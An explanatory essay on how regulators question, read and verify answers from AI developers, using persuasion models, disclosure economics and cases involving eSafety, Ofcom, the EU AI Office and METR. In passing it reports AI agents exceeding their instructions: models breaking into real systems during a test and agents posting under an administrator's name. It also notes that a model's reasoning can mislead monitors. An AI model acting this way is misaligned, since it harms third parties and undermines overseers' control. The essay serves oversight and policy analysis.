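Anyone who announces the conditions for a favourable decision also shows people how to claim that they meet them. *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2012) introduces this problem with a story about a person called M.R., who tried to enter a full bar in Tel Aviv. The hostess explained that when the bar was full, people could get in only if they were meeting a friend inside. M.R. told her that a friend was already there, and later admitted that without her explanation it would have been hard to choose the right lie.

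In their model, people start from the truth and change only the answers that a broken rule tells them to change. The wording of a rule can then matter even if its content stays the same. Suppose an examiner wants people who have the same attitude, positive or negative, towards three scenarios. Of the eight possible sets of answers, two qualify. The examiner could announce any of three rules, all of which accept exactly those two sets:

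- "The second and third answers must match the first." Everyone can pass by correcting the second and third answers.
- "The second answer must match the first, and the third must match the second." People with six of the eight sets can pass. Someone whose true answers are yes, no, no corrects the second answer to yes, but then the third no longer matches it.
- The examiner arranges the scenarios in a circle and says that whenever two neighbouring answers differ, the next answer must match the second of the two. Only the people who really qualify can pass, because each correction leads everyone else to another failing set.

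Glazer and Rubinstein also tested the idea on volunteers who had taken a course in game theory. They asked the volunteers when they went to bed, which of two cakes they preferred, and whether they were born on an odd or even day. They then showed the volunteers six rules about which combinations of answers would qualify for a lottery with a $100 prize, and asked the questions again. Among people whose first answers already met the rules, 80% gave qualifying answers the second time. Among those whose first answers didn't, the share was 54% if the rules steered them towards a qualifying combination and 36% if the rules steered them towards another failing one. People who gave qualifying answers the second time took a median of 317 seconds in the last group, compared with 125 seconds in the first.

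Because the experimenters had each person's answers from before the rules appeared, they could see who changed them afterwards. Officials can get the same benefit in a written inquiry by asking the open question first and explaining only later what they consider adequate. A form doesn't offer this benefit, because the company can read every field before it fills in the first one.

The model applies to people who are under pressure and have little time and no expert advice. AI developers have weeks to answer, along with lawyers and their own AI models, so a cleverly worded rule is unlikely to confuse them for long. They are even better placed than M.R. to benefit from a rule that shows which answers officials want.

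Indirect questions may make bluffing harder. In *Complex Questionnaires*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2014) imagine somebody looking for scholars who are interested in at least two of law, economics and history. If the questionnaire asks about each subject directly, an applicant who can spot simple patterns among the accepted answers will notice that anyone who says no to one subject must say yes to the other two, and can then pass every time. The questionnaire could instead ask about three books, each known only to scholars interested in a different pair of the subjects. A qualified scholar knows either one of the books or all three. No single answer now determines another, and an applicant who bluffs passes half the time. With a better set of seven questions, the chance falls to one in three.

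Adding a question can help a bluffer. In one example, an extra question provides another clue and raises the bluffer's chance of success from 3/4 to 4/5. A respondent who can spot sufficiently complicated patterns always succeeds, whatever the questionnaire.

A regulator could ask an AI developer "Do you monitor internal use?" indirectly by asking how many alerts the monitor raised last month, how many of them a person reviewed, and how long the median review took. A company without a working monitor would have to invent figures that fit together. Such questions work less well where completed forms are public. Glazer and Rubinstein assume that respondents know some patterns in the accepted answers but cannot copy a whole set of them, whereas a developer could copy a whole set from a competitor's public form.

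### Preparing for known questions

Companies prepare differently when they know the questions in advance. Suppose 100 safety topics matter and a form names 20 of them. The form gives companies a reason to prepare for those 20 but not for the other 80. Suppose officials instead draw 20 topics at random and reveal them only when they send the letter. Each topic then has a 1 in 5 chance of coming up, so a company gains from preparing for it only if one fifth of the expected penalty for being unprepared exceeds the cost of preparing.

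If each topic costs €1 million to prepare, a company that cares only about the penalty would do the following.

| Expected penalty per topic, if officials ask about it | Topics it prepares for the form | Topics it prepares for the random draw |
|---|---|---|
| €0.5 million | 0 | 0 |
| €3 million | 20 | 0 |
| €10 million | 20 | 100 |

The random draw works far better than the form when penalties are large, but worse when they are moderate. If the penalty is between one and five times the cost of preparation, companies do the work on 20 topics under the form and on none under the draw. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would justify spending at most $200,000 on a topic with a 1 in 5 chance of coming up. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would justify spending up to €120 million. The expected penalty is lower than the maximum fines imply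 in both places, because officials have to notice the failure, prove it and decide to impose the full fine.

Companies can prepare for a question by fixing the safeguard it covers or by having lawyers polish the answer. Officials want companies to fix safeguards, so they should say clearly which ones they will ask about. But if a company would only polish its answer, officials learn more when it doesn't expect the question. Companies can prepare in both ways for a fixed form. A deadline of a few days gives them time to polish an answer but rarely enough to fix a safeguard.

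The form has other advantages. If 20 of the topics account for most of the danger, a form can ask about all of them, whereas a random draw of 20 topics would include only four of them on average. Two companies with separate random draws would also have only about four topics in common, which would leave officials little to compare. Officials could send every company the same 20 random topics, but they would have to write to all the companies at once, because otherwise the first recipients could warn the rest.

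A related trade-off arises when officials can check only a small part of what a company tells them. In Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, a listener hears a speaker's claims and can verify only one fact before deciding. The listener can either announce a fixed standard and let the speaker choose which fact to show, or check one of the speaker's claims at random. The table gives the chance of a wrong decision in three of the paper's examples, restated in terms of safety, assuming every combination of facts is equally likely.

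| What officials want to establish | Best fixed standard | Random check |
|---|---|---|
| Two safety scores between 0 and 1 add up to at least 1 | 17% | 25% |
| At least two of three safeguards work | 25% | 19% |
| Two records of an event, each with ten possible values, differ | 9% | 5% |

The fixed standard works better in the first row because one high score is good evidence about the total. Officials tell the company to show them a score of at least two thirds. In the last row, one record alone is no evidence of whether the two differ. A company whose records match has to lie about one of them to claim that they differ, and a random check exposes the lie half the time. A predictable rule therefore suits facts that are informative individually, while surprise is more useful for testing whether an account is consistent.

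Officials tend to ask about whatever has just gone wrong, so the topics of written inquiries are not random. Any developer could have guessed in September 2026 that the next letter would be about containment. To get the effect in the calculation, officials would have to choose some topics without regard to recent events.

### How AI developers differ from the companies in the models

Grossman assumes that buyer and seller will never meet again, because that gives the seller the strongest reason to mislead. AI developers will deal with the same regulators for years, which ought to make them more candid. Repeated dealings also make random questions harder to ignore. A topic with a 1 in 5 chance of being asked about each year has a 67% chance of coming up at least once in five years. A lasting safeguard is therefore worth more than in the one-year calculation, though few AI safeguards stay adequate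 for five years.

Repeated dealings can also lead a company to disclose less. Bird, an economist at Tel Aviv University, finds that repeated dealings increase disclosure by firms that lose little from it and reduce disclosure by firms that lose a lot. One plausible reason is that a company that answers in detail once will look suspicious if it later answers briefly. A developer with many trade secrets might therefore give short answers from the start.

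Companies' answers also depend on how the regulator behaves. *Relational Communication* (Kolotilin and Li, 2019) studies repeated communication between two sides who can also make voluntary payments to each other. Full disclosure is always sustainable, but some vagueness is better for the relationship when the receiver's decisions respond strongly to information, because extreme news tempts the receiver to break their agreement. A regulator cannot take payments, but it can offer leniency or lighter paperwork. If it has led companies to expect a measured response to bad news, it will be most tempted to break that promise when a company reports something alarming. Companies can foresee this, which is a reason to expect them to be less candid about their worst findings than about ordinary ones. Even if vagueness helps the relationship, it would not be acceptable in reports of a danger to the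 public.

Unravelling can happen even with few frontier developers, since Grossman's argument works with a single seller. The small number may even help. *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics* (Dye and Sridharan, 1995) describes how, after Citibank reported the level of default on its loans to poorer countries, other banks made similar announcements. When one company publishes a test result, officials have more reason to think that its rivals have run the same test. If their estimate of that probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the threshold in Dye's model falls from 0.41 to 0.24, and some silent companies will decide to publish. Anthropic's disclosure nine days after OpenAI's in July 2026 looks similar from outside, but Anthropic was searching for evidence it did not know it had, which the model leaves out. With only a dozen companies, officials also have little basis for estimating how many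 have run a given test, so they have to guess the probability or ask the companies.

The assumption that disclosure is free fails when companies face liability. Suppose every company has tested, everyone knows it, and publishing a result hurts a company as much as a drop of 0.1 in its estimated safety, because plaintiffs or competitors can use what it reveals. Companies below 0.2 then stay silent. A company at 0.2 gains nothing by publishing, because it ends up with the equivalent of 0.1, the average safety of the silent companies. If bad results are more costly to publish, as they would be in a lawsuit over harm, more of the worst companies stay silent. A regulator can lower this cost by keeping answers confidential, although courts may be able to obtain the documents anyway. Trade secrets have a similar effect, and *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) uses them to explain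 why managers disclose selectively. The paper also defends the assumption that outsiders can verify what managers know, because managers learn much of it from written budgets. AI developers likewise learn much of what they know from test logs and transcripts, which officials can request.

A company's willingness to accept liability could also reveal something about the quality of its product. In another version of Grossman's model, buyers cannot check how well a product is made but can see whether it breaks down, and a seller who refuses a full warranty reveals doubts about it. A regulator would learn less from whether an AI developer accepts unlimited liability, because Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the seller's quality, while harm from an AI model also depends on its users and on attackers. No company could pay for the largest disasters either, so its promise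 to do so would prove little.

All of these models assume that a company can interpret its own test results correctly. Suppose half of all AI models are dangerous, and a test passes 90% of the safe ones and 50% of the dangerous ones. If a company runs the test and truthfully reports a pass, the chance that its model is safe rises only from 50% to 64%. A company that trusts its test too much will willingly disclose the pass and believe it has told officials everything important. Neither penalties for lying nor suspicion of silence would change its answer. Officials would have to ask how often the test passes models known to be dangerous, which the company may never have measured.

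## Reading the answers and checking them

Officials have to work out whether a reply answers the question before they can check whether it is true. The first task mostly takes careful reading. The second, verification, means testing the reply against evidence that the company did not choose. Verification can take an afternoon with published documents or weeks of running a model.

### Eight ways an answer can fail

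| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| Left blank | The company has answered fewer numbered questions than officials asked |
| Generic | The text would still be true with a competitor's name on it |
| Answers a narrower question | The answer contains a limiting word that the question did not, such as "confirmed", "public" or "known" |
| Policy in place of practice | Everything is in the habitual present ("we review", "we monitor"), with no dates or counts |
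| Total without a denominator | A reader cannot finish the phrase "out of..." |
| Too much material | The company cites whole documents without page numbers |
| Late | The company confirms an event only after outsiders have described it |
| Wrong | The answer conflicts with a record, a supplier or an earlier answer; often there is no sign in the text |

An honest answer can cover less than the question. Anthropic's first count of its cybersecurity incidents missed a fourth because, as the company explained in September, it had looked only at transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. To learn the true total, officials would have had to ask about the other transcripts too.

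A company's stated policy may not match its practice, as the gap in Anthropic's biological classifiers showed. Officials can ask when the company last checked that a safeguard was running and what the check found.

Missing denominators are easier to spot. In one set of tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%. Without the total number of runs, a reader couldn't calculate that rate.

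A company can answer a regulator's letter by the deadline and still be late, if it should have mentioned the matter months before. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, writes that OpenAI seems to have known about its agents' use of a wiki many months before the story came out in September. By 26 May the agents were posting under the name of one of the wiki's administrators. Officials can ask when anyone at the company first learned of an event and compare that date with when they heard of it themselves.

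An answer can also be wrong because the company explained an event before it had finished investigating. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its models' break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked this back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. The misconfiguration was real, but Anthropic had also dismissed another cause. When a company does this, officials should ask what evidence ruled the other cause out.

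### Blank and generic replies in Australia

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, sends technology companies written questions and publishes much of what it learns. According to eSafety's *Service Provider Notification to X Corp* (2023), the commissioner gave Twitter, Inc. a notice on 22 February 2023 that required the company to report on how it was meeting the government's Basic Online Safety Expectations. The questions, listed in a schedule to the notice, concerned child sexual exploitation and abuse. Other large companies received notices at the same time.

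Twitter soon merged into X Corp, which submitted a report. eSafety alleged that the company had left some questions unanswered and had not answered others truthfully and accurately. One gap was the number of safety and public policy staff remaining after the change of ownership in October 2022, according to RTTNews' *Elon Musk's X Fined By Australia's Regulator Over Child Abuse Content*. A company should know how many people it employs, so failing to answer such a question is more suspicious than failing to answer one about a test it may never have run.

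Google's reply failed in a different way. It gave generic answers to specific questions, and it supplied combined figures when eSafety had asked about individual services. eSafety issued a formal warning. A combined figure can hide poor results on a small service. Suppose a company removes 1,000 abusive files and found 900 of them without a user's report, for an overall rate of 90%. If 950 of the files were on one service and 50 on another, the company could have found none of the 50. An AI developer could likewise report that a monitor reads 99% of its internal traffic while the remaining 1% comes from the agents with the most powerful permissions.

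The Australian replies did contain useful facts. The share of child abuse material that Twitter detected proactively fell from 90% to 75% in the three months after the takeover, though it later improved. An outsider could have guessed that staff cuts would lower this share, but not by how much.

eSafety took more than three years to obtain a penalty against X. It issued an infringement notice for A$610,500 in September 2023 and went to court after X did not pay. X also contested whether it had to answer a notice addressed to Twitter, Inc., a company that no longer existed. In July 2025 the Full Federal Court held that it did (eSafety, *X Corp penalised after failing to fully comply with transparency notice*). According to the Federal Court of Australia, X then admitted that it had not prepared its report "in the manner and form required". The court imposed a A$650,000 penalty in 2026 (Cosoleto,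 *X Corp fined $650k over child abuse notice failure*).

X paid A$39,500 more than the original infringement notice, not counting legal costs. For a company of that size, the extra three years cost almost nothing. eSafety had publicly named the unanswered questions in October 2023, which was much faster than the penalty and may have put more pressure on X, although the company still chose to fight. A regulator of frontier AI would need answers sooner, because an answer about a 2023 model would be of little use in 2026.

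The admission about "manner and form" is useful to anyone drafting a notice. eSafety treated both blank and inaccurate answers as failures to report in the way the notice required. If a notice requires the company to answer every question separately, officials can prove a failure by pointing to a blank answer, without establishing why the company left it blank.

In October 2025 eSafety sent notices to the companies behind the AI companions Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, asking how they protect children from sexually explicit conversations and from encouragement of suicide or self-harm. A month earlier, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had put overlapping questions to Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI. A company that answers two regulators on the same subject has to give them consistent answers, and the FTC can compare anything eSafety publishes with its own records.

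### A precise answer that was wrong

In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom asked Fenix, the company that runs OnlyFans, how it keeps children off the site. OnlyFans used software that estimates a person's age from an image of their face. These estimates can be off by a few years, so the operator sets a "challenge age" above 18, and anyone the software estimates to be younger than that has to prove their age in another way. Fenix reported a challenge age of 23.

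According to Vox Markets, the software's supplier told Fenix in January 2024 that the setting was actually 20, and it had been 20 since November 2021. Fenix informed Ofcom, which opened an investigation in May and later fined the company £1.05 million for inaccurate answers to two statutory requests. SCL's *Ofcom fines provider of OnlyFans £1.05 million* reports that Fenix took more than 16 months to discover the error, and that Ofcom expects companies to cross-check information before they submit it.

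A careful reader would have had no reason to suspect the answer, because it was specific and numerical and addressed the question. Fenix had in effect reported its policy, the setting it thought it had, when Ofcom wanted the setting in use. A fixed template or a follow-up question to the same people would have produced the same wrong number. Ofcom could have caught the error by asking for a record of the current configuration or by writing to the supplier.

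Fenix was fined even though it reported its own mistake, so another company that finds an old error might keep quiet. But if a regulator forgave every late correction, companies would have less reason to check their answers before sending them. A regulator could partly solve this problem by reducing the fine when a company corrects an error promptly and charging the full amount when officials find the error themselves.

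Ofcom has also fined companies for not answering its information requests, usually much less than for the underlying offence. In February 2026 it fined the pornography company 8579 LLC £1.35 million for having no age checks and another £50,000 for failing to respond to an information request (Ofcom, 2026). In May it fined Youngtek Solutions £500,000 and £100,000 for the same two failings. In July it fined the provider of fapello.com £600,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for not answering on time. A company that expected an honest answer to expose the larger offence would save money by not answering, as long as officials had no other way to find out.

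They did have another way to find out, since anyone can visit a website and see whether it checks ages. Outsiders can't see how well an AI company monitors its internal models, so a small penalty for silence would do more damage in AI regulation than it did here. The EU's maximum fine for ignoring a request is as high as the one for breaking the safety rules, which on paper removes the advantage of staying silent.

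Some recipients ignore small fines as well. Ofcom fined the message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for failing to answer two requests, one of which concerned its worldwide revenue. BetaNews' *UK regulators hit 4chan with paltry fine for failure to comply* reports a further penalty of £100 a day for at most 60 days, or up to £6,000. Ofcom needs revenue figures to work out how large a fine it may impose, so a company that withholds them makes the next penalty harder to set.

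### When the reply is too long

A company can also defeat a question by answering it at enormous length. Wendy Wagner, an American scholar of administrative law, called this "information capture" in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). She defined it as the use of excessive information, and the effort needed to process it, to gain control over a regulator's decisions. A company can do this without bribing or persuading anybody. It sends more technical detail than officials and rival groups can read, and those with the fewest staff drop out first.

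Wagner blames the rules at least as much as the companies. American agencies have to consider all the significant comments they receive on a proposed rule, and a company usually can't raise a point in court unless it raised it with the agency first, so its lawyers put in everything. The agency has to do the reading, and no rule gives the company a reason to send less. Wagner and two colleagues later studied about 90 rules on toxic air pollution and found that industry had far more contact with the Environmental Protection Agency than public interest groups did, much of it before the agency had published a proposal.

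Her evidence comes from rulemaking, where anyone may submit anything. Officials who write their own questions are in a stronger position because they can limit the scope and format of the answers. The European Commission has done this for one stage of its AI proceedings, requiring developers to respond to preliminary findings "succinctly" and in at most 50 pages, with a minimum font size and no more than 4,700 characters per page. Annexes do not count towards the limit if they serve purely as evidence and are proportionate in number and length. Lawyers will no doubt try to put arguments in the annexes, but officials can at least require the argument itself to be short. The limit does not apply to answers to the Commission's ordinary requests for information, so officials have to set their own limits for those.

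Language models can now review files too large for a team of officials to read. When Anthropic widened its search for incidents, it first scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that remained, about 2%, so it could not find incidents in transcripts the first scan had removed. Language models also make it easier for a company to write a long reply. Officials are better off asking for an index and a page reference for each answer than relying on software to find what the company would rather not highlight.

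### Checking an answer, cheapest method first

Officials can check an answer only if it contains a claim that could turn out to be false. Cotra objects to the current enthusiasm for "verifying" and "auditing" AI developers because developers do not make structured, standardised claims about risk. An auditor can check a statement like "In October the monitor read 98% of our coding agents' transcripts", but not "We take internal monitoring seriously". Officials can get checkable statements by asking for them.

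The easiest check is to compare the answer with the company's system cards, its replies to other regulators and its own answer from last year. Regulators can also compare it with rivals' answers. If eleven developers report near misses and the twelfth reports none, the twelfth is either unusually safe or not looking for them. These comparisons take little more than reading time, but they find only inconsistencies, so they would not have caught Fenix, which gave the same wrong figure twice.

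The next step is to ask for the underlying record, meaning the configuration file for a setting or the minutes for a meeting. Officials should choose the records themselves, preferably at random, because a company that picks its own examples will pick favorable ones. If officials draw 300 records at random and none shows the problem, they can be about 95% confident that it affects fewer than 1% of all records. A clean sample of this size is reassuring only about common problems. Anthropic found four incidents in about 481 million transcripts. If each took up one transcript, a random sample of 300 would have had roughly a 1 in 400,000 chance of including any of them.

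For rare events, officials have to rely on the company's search and check how good it was. One way is to see whether it finds known cases. Anthropic's wider scan found all four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but the company designed the scan after studying those four. Planting a few unfamiliar cases and seeing whether the search finds them would be a harder test.

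Interviews take up more of the time of people who know the subject, on both sides. They are good for finding out how a written policy works in practice, and an official can ask two engineers the same question separately. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received internal materials, got answers to written questions and interviewed staff. For a review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) got answers to more than two dozen questions. It also used its own earlier measurements of how long a task the model can complete, which it had made without Anthropic's involvement. Interviewees may be loyal or nervous, particularly with a company lawyer in the room, so officials will usually want a document that confirms what they hear.

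Whistleblowers and incident reports can reveal things that officials did not know to ask about. In 2021 Facebook told its Oversight Board, a body that reviews its content decisions, that a special review system for prominent users applied to "a small number of decisions". The Wall Street Journal reported, from internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen had copied, that the system had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. The board complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming. The board could see that Facebook had given no total to compare "a small number" with, but without the documents it could only have asked for one and hoped for an honest answer.

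Officials cannot schedule a disclosure by an employee, and the employee may know only part of what happened or may hold a grudge. A tip is most valuable when it includes the name of a document, because officials can then request that document from the company. Incident reports are more regular but come from the company itself. Reports from victims, suppliers and customers are a better check, because the owners of a hacked system, for example, know what happened to it regardless of what the developer says.

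The most expensive method is to test the model. The UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes nine runs in which the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The institute published its own account on 4 August and a second, independent report alongside Anthropic's assessment in October. Readers therefore have accounts from both the tester and the developer, which is rare.

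If the institute had instead asked a company that had run the same 43 tests for five random transcripts, it would have had about a 71% chance of seeing at least one bad run. That is reasonable for such a small request, and much higher than the 5% chance of seeing behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs. But the institute's own test did not depend on anyone else having thought of the exercise or kept the transcripts.

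A regulator that runs dangerous tests can cause the harm it was set up to prevent. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as it normally did at the time, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. The institute has since stopped enabling internet access by default.

### What the EU may demand under Article 92

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when the information it got by asking is insufficient to judge whether the provider complies, so written questions normally come first. The Commission may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from its scientific panel.

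Under the implementing regulation that the European Commission adopted in July 2026, a decision to demand access must specify the technical means, the components and the time limit. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and it can go far beyond what a customer gets:

- the model itself, through the interface that software developers use or from inside the company;
- the source code and the model's weights;
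- the infrastructure on which the model runs;
- the means to inspect and change the state of the system while someone is interacting with it;
- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

The last item means officials don't have to know what to ask for. If a company's staff can use a helpful-only version of the model or read the monitor's logs, the Commission can ask for the same access. The provider must also ensure that no technical or other constraint seriously hinders the evaluation. It could not, for example, offer access too slow for a large test. The Commission may set minimum speeds in advance.

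It can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, as far as necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. Otherwise, the provider could read the test questions and train its next model on them, or learn what officials were worried about. But the logs are also a security measure, so someone would have to watch for misuse of the access while logging is off.

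The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work, from a standing list, through an open call or directly from the scientific panel. When it assesses their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with the provider or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically rule an expert out, which matters because organisations learn to evaluate frontier models mostly by working with the companies that build them. The provider may object to an expert in writing, and the experts must protect any secrets they see.

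The Commission can fine a company for refusing access, up to the same maximum as for ignoring a letter. It generally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for information, demand for access or invitation to a structured dialogue restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court. An error that takes 16 months to surface, as Fenix's did, would be well within the limit.

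By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced any Article 92 evaluations, so nobody knows how willingly a developer would hand over its weights or how long a court challenge might delay an evaluation. The prospect of an evaluation may still improve written answers, because a company takes a greater risk in saying its monitor works if it knows officials could later examine the monitor than if it expects only another letter.

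### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

METR reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report twice in the autumn of 2026 with very different access, so the two reviews give some idea of what a reader gains from seeing more. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report has 186 pages, and Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic supports the rating with eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that its analysis of possible threats is sufficient.

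Jurkovic and colleagues, who published the first review on 20 October, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. They made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic but altered none of their conclusions.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of July was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

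The reason for a risk rating matters as much as the rating. If the risk is low because the safeguards work, a more capable model with the same safeguards may be acceptable, but if it is low because the model can't do enough damage, the rating no longer holds once a model can. A template with only an "overall risk" field would have recorded "low" from both Anthropic and its reviewers, and officials would have missed that the two disagreed about why.

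The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. After reading them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding them, since a list of what a monitor misses would help anyone trying to evade it, including a model later trained on the text. But readers of the public version would have formed too favourable an impression even if every sentence in it was true.

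An outsider can test a prepared report's argument just by reading it. Jurkovic and colleagues could see, without visiting the company, that the evidence did not support much confidence. They could not tell which examples were also missing from the internal version, either because its writers left them out or because nobody at Anthropic had noticed them. EU officials reading a developer's Model Report start from a similar position, but they can write back to the developer.

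METR has dealt with redactions in its other reviews by telling readers whether the missing text matters. Its evaluators judged the redactions in the Opus 4.6 report against four criteria. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR states that, except where noted, none of the companies' other redactions were important to its conclusions. When Anthropic's February risk report was due to change after METR's criticism, METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an account of the differences. A regulator could do the same with confidential answers, so the public would at least know whether it was missing something important.

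METR's access improved in October. On the 15th, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and workspace. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), an article on a Japanese news site, reported that Anthropic kept no veto over their risk analysis.

The second review, published on 5 November, covers automated research. In it, METR differed from Anthropic on a specific point, the early warning threshold. The two reviews cover different risks, so the sharper finding cannot be attributed entirely to the extra access.

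The second review is part of a larger study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR listed what it could and could not discuss, though it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing their content. The public therefore has to take much of the assessment on trust. A regulator with confidentiality rules could read the evidence itself but might still not get a clear answer, because much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure what it showed overall.

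## Staffing the regulator to ask useful questions

Officials will seldom interpret the evidence better than METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers, who work on these problems full time. But officials still need a good deal of knowledge to ask questions whose answers teach them something.

A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information if officials thought both answers equally likely, and less if they could have guessed it. Suppose they are 99% sure that a developer monitors its models. Asking about it yields 0.08 bits on average, so a dozen such questions yield slightly less information than one question whose two answers seem equally likely. A surprising "no" would be valuable, so some obvious questions are still worth asking. But to find questions whose answers they can't predict, officials have to know where companies differ and where safeguards tend to fail. An official who didn't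 know that a model's written reasoning can mislead a monitor would have had no reason to ask what Anthropic's monitor reads.

Officials may not even know that an incident has happened. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

### Five kinds of technical capacity

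A regulator needs skills besides AI research to run an inquiry. People who say that a regulator lacks "technical capacity" usually mean that it employs too few AI researchers.

| What officials need | What goes wrong without it | Does a template need it too? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of how companies train and test models | They ask about safeguards that every company has | Yes, when drafting and revising the form |
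| Knowledge of one company's organisation | Their question reaches a team that doesn't hold the answer | Hardly |
| Ability to read test results critically | They take a score at face value | Only for fields that call for judgment |
| Ability to draft enforceable requests | The company disputes the question, or they can't prove that the answer is incomplete | Yes, when drafting |
| Ability to keep secrets safe | A leak helps attackers or rivals, and the next reply is shorter | Yes, unless every answer is public |

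The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a recruitment notice from July, describes four jobs that share this work. Technology specialists may have expertise in training, computing hardware, the security of model weights, or a particular danger such as loss of control. The notice also invites people who can use game theory to model the incentives of companies and regulators. Legal officers need two or three years of relevant experience, including hands-on work on compliance checks, audits or investigations. Operations specialists track each provider's dealings with the office and flag inconsistencies and missed deadlines, while paralegals organise the files and do a first review of the evidence.

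The operations job is easy to undervalue. The person who keeps a company's file is the most likely to notice if its October reply contradicts what it wrote in August, and that person doesn't have to be an AI scientist.

Drafting a template requires expertise for a few months at a time, so a regulator can hire specialists temporarily. But an inquiry requires all five abilities at once, for as long as the correspondence lasts. An official reading a reply must notice when a score looks odd, know which team produced it, and word the next question so that the company has to answer it.

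### The staff and powers that regulators have now

According to the European Commission's website, the AI Office has more than 125 staff in six units. Earlier in 2026, Henna Virkkunen put the number at 140, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Some of the other units promote AI research and innovation. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 staff in the two units that enforce the Act. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 in the unit that evaluates models, and these are part of the 71 if both articles counted the same way.

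The Commission wrote to more than 30 companies in August, so 71 officials amount to a little over two per company. If all of them worked on five leading developers, there would be about 14 per developer, close to the 15 to 20 people the US Federal Reserve had at each of the largest banks it supervised in 2014. But they can't all work on those developers, because the AI Office also oversees chatbots and other systems that a company builds on its own model, as well as AI inside very large online platforms and search engines.

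The Commission expects to fill about 40 more posts in these two units during 2027, if the budget allows. That would bring them to about 111 staff if nobody leaves. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

The terms of employment limit whom the office can hire. The new posts are open only to EU citizens who speak two EU languages and pass a general selection test. The first contract lasts one year, and extensions can bring the total to six. Pay follows the EU's general rules for contract staff, so the office can do little to raise an offer when a developer wants to hire the same person.

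The EU AI Office hired 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, and its safety unit attracted people from Google and the UK AI Security Institute, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Senior posts were harder to fill. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that the safety unit had no head from June 2024 until December 2025. The vacancy covered part of the year in which companies and officials were supposed to prepare for enforcement.

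In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), tests frontier models for the Commerce Department. Members of Congress put its annual funding at $10 million in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). NIST, the standards institute that houses the centre, put the figure at $11 million in its 2027 budget request and asked for another $16 million and 34 posts. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated the centre's operating budget at $15 million and still considered it far too small. In June, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by NIST officials, gave a target of $28 million in total, slightly higher than the budget request. Congress had not yet decided at that point.

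NIST planned to pay most of the new AI scientists $143,913 a year and the more senior ones $169,279, well below what leading developers pay experienced researchers. The increase is about $470,000 per new post, so much of it must be for things other than salaries, such as computing power.

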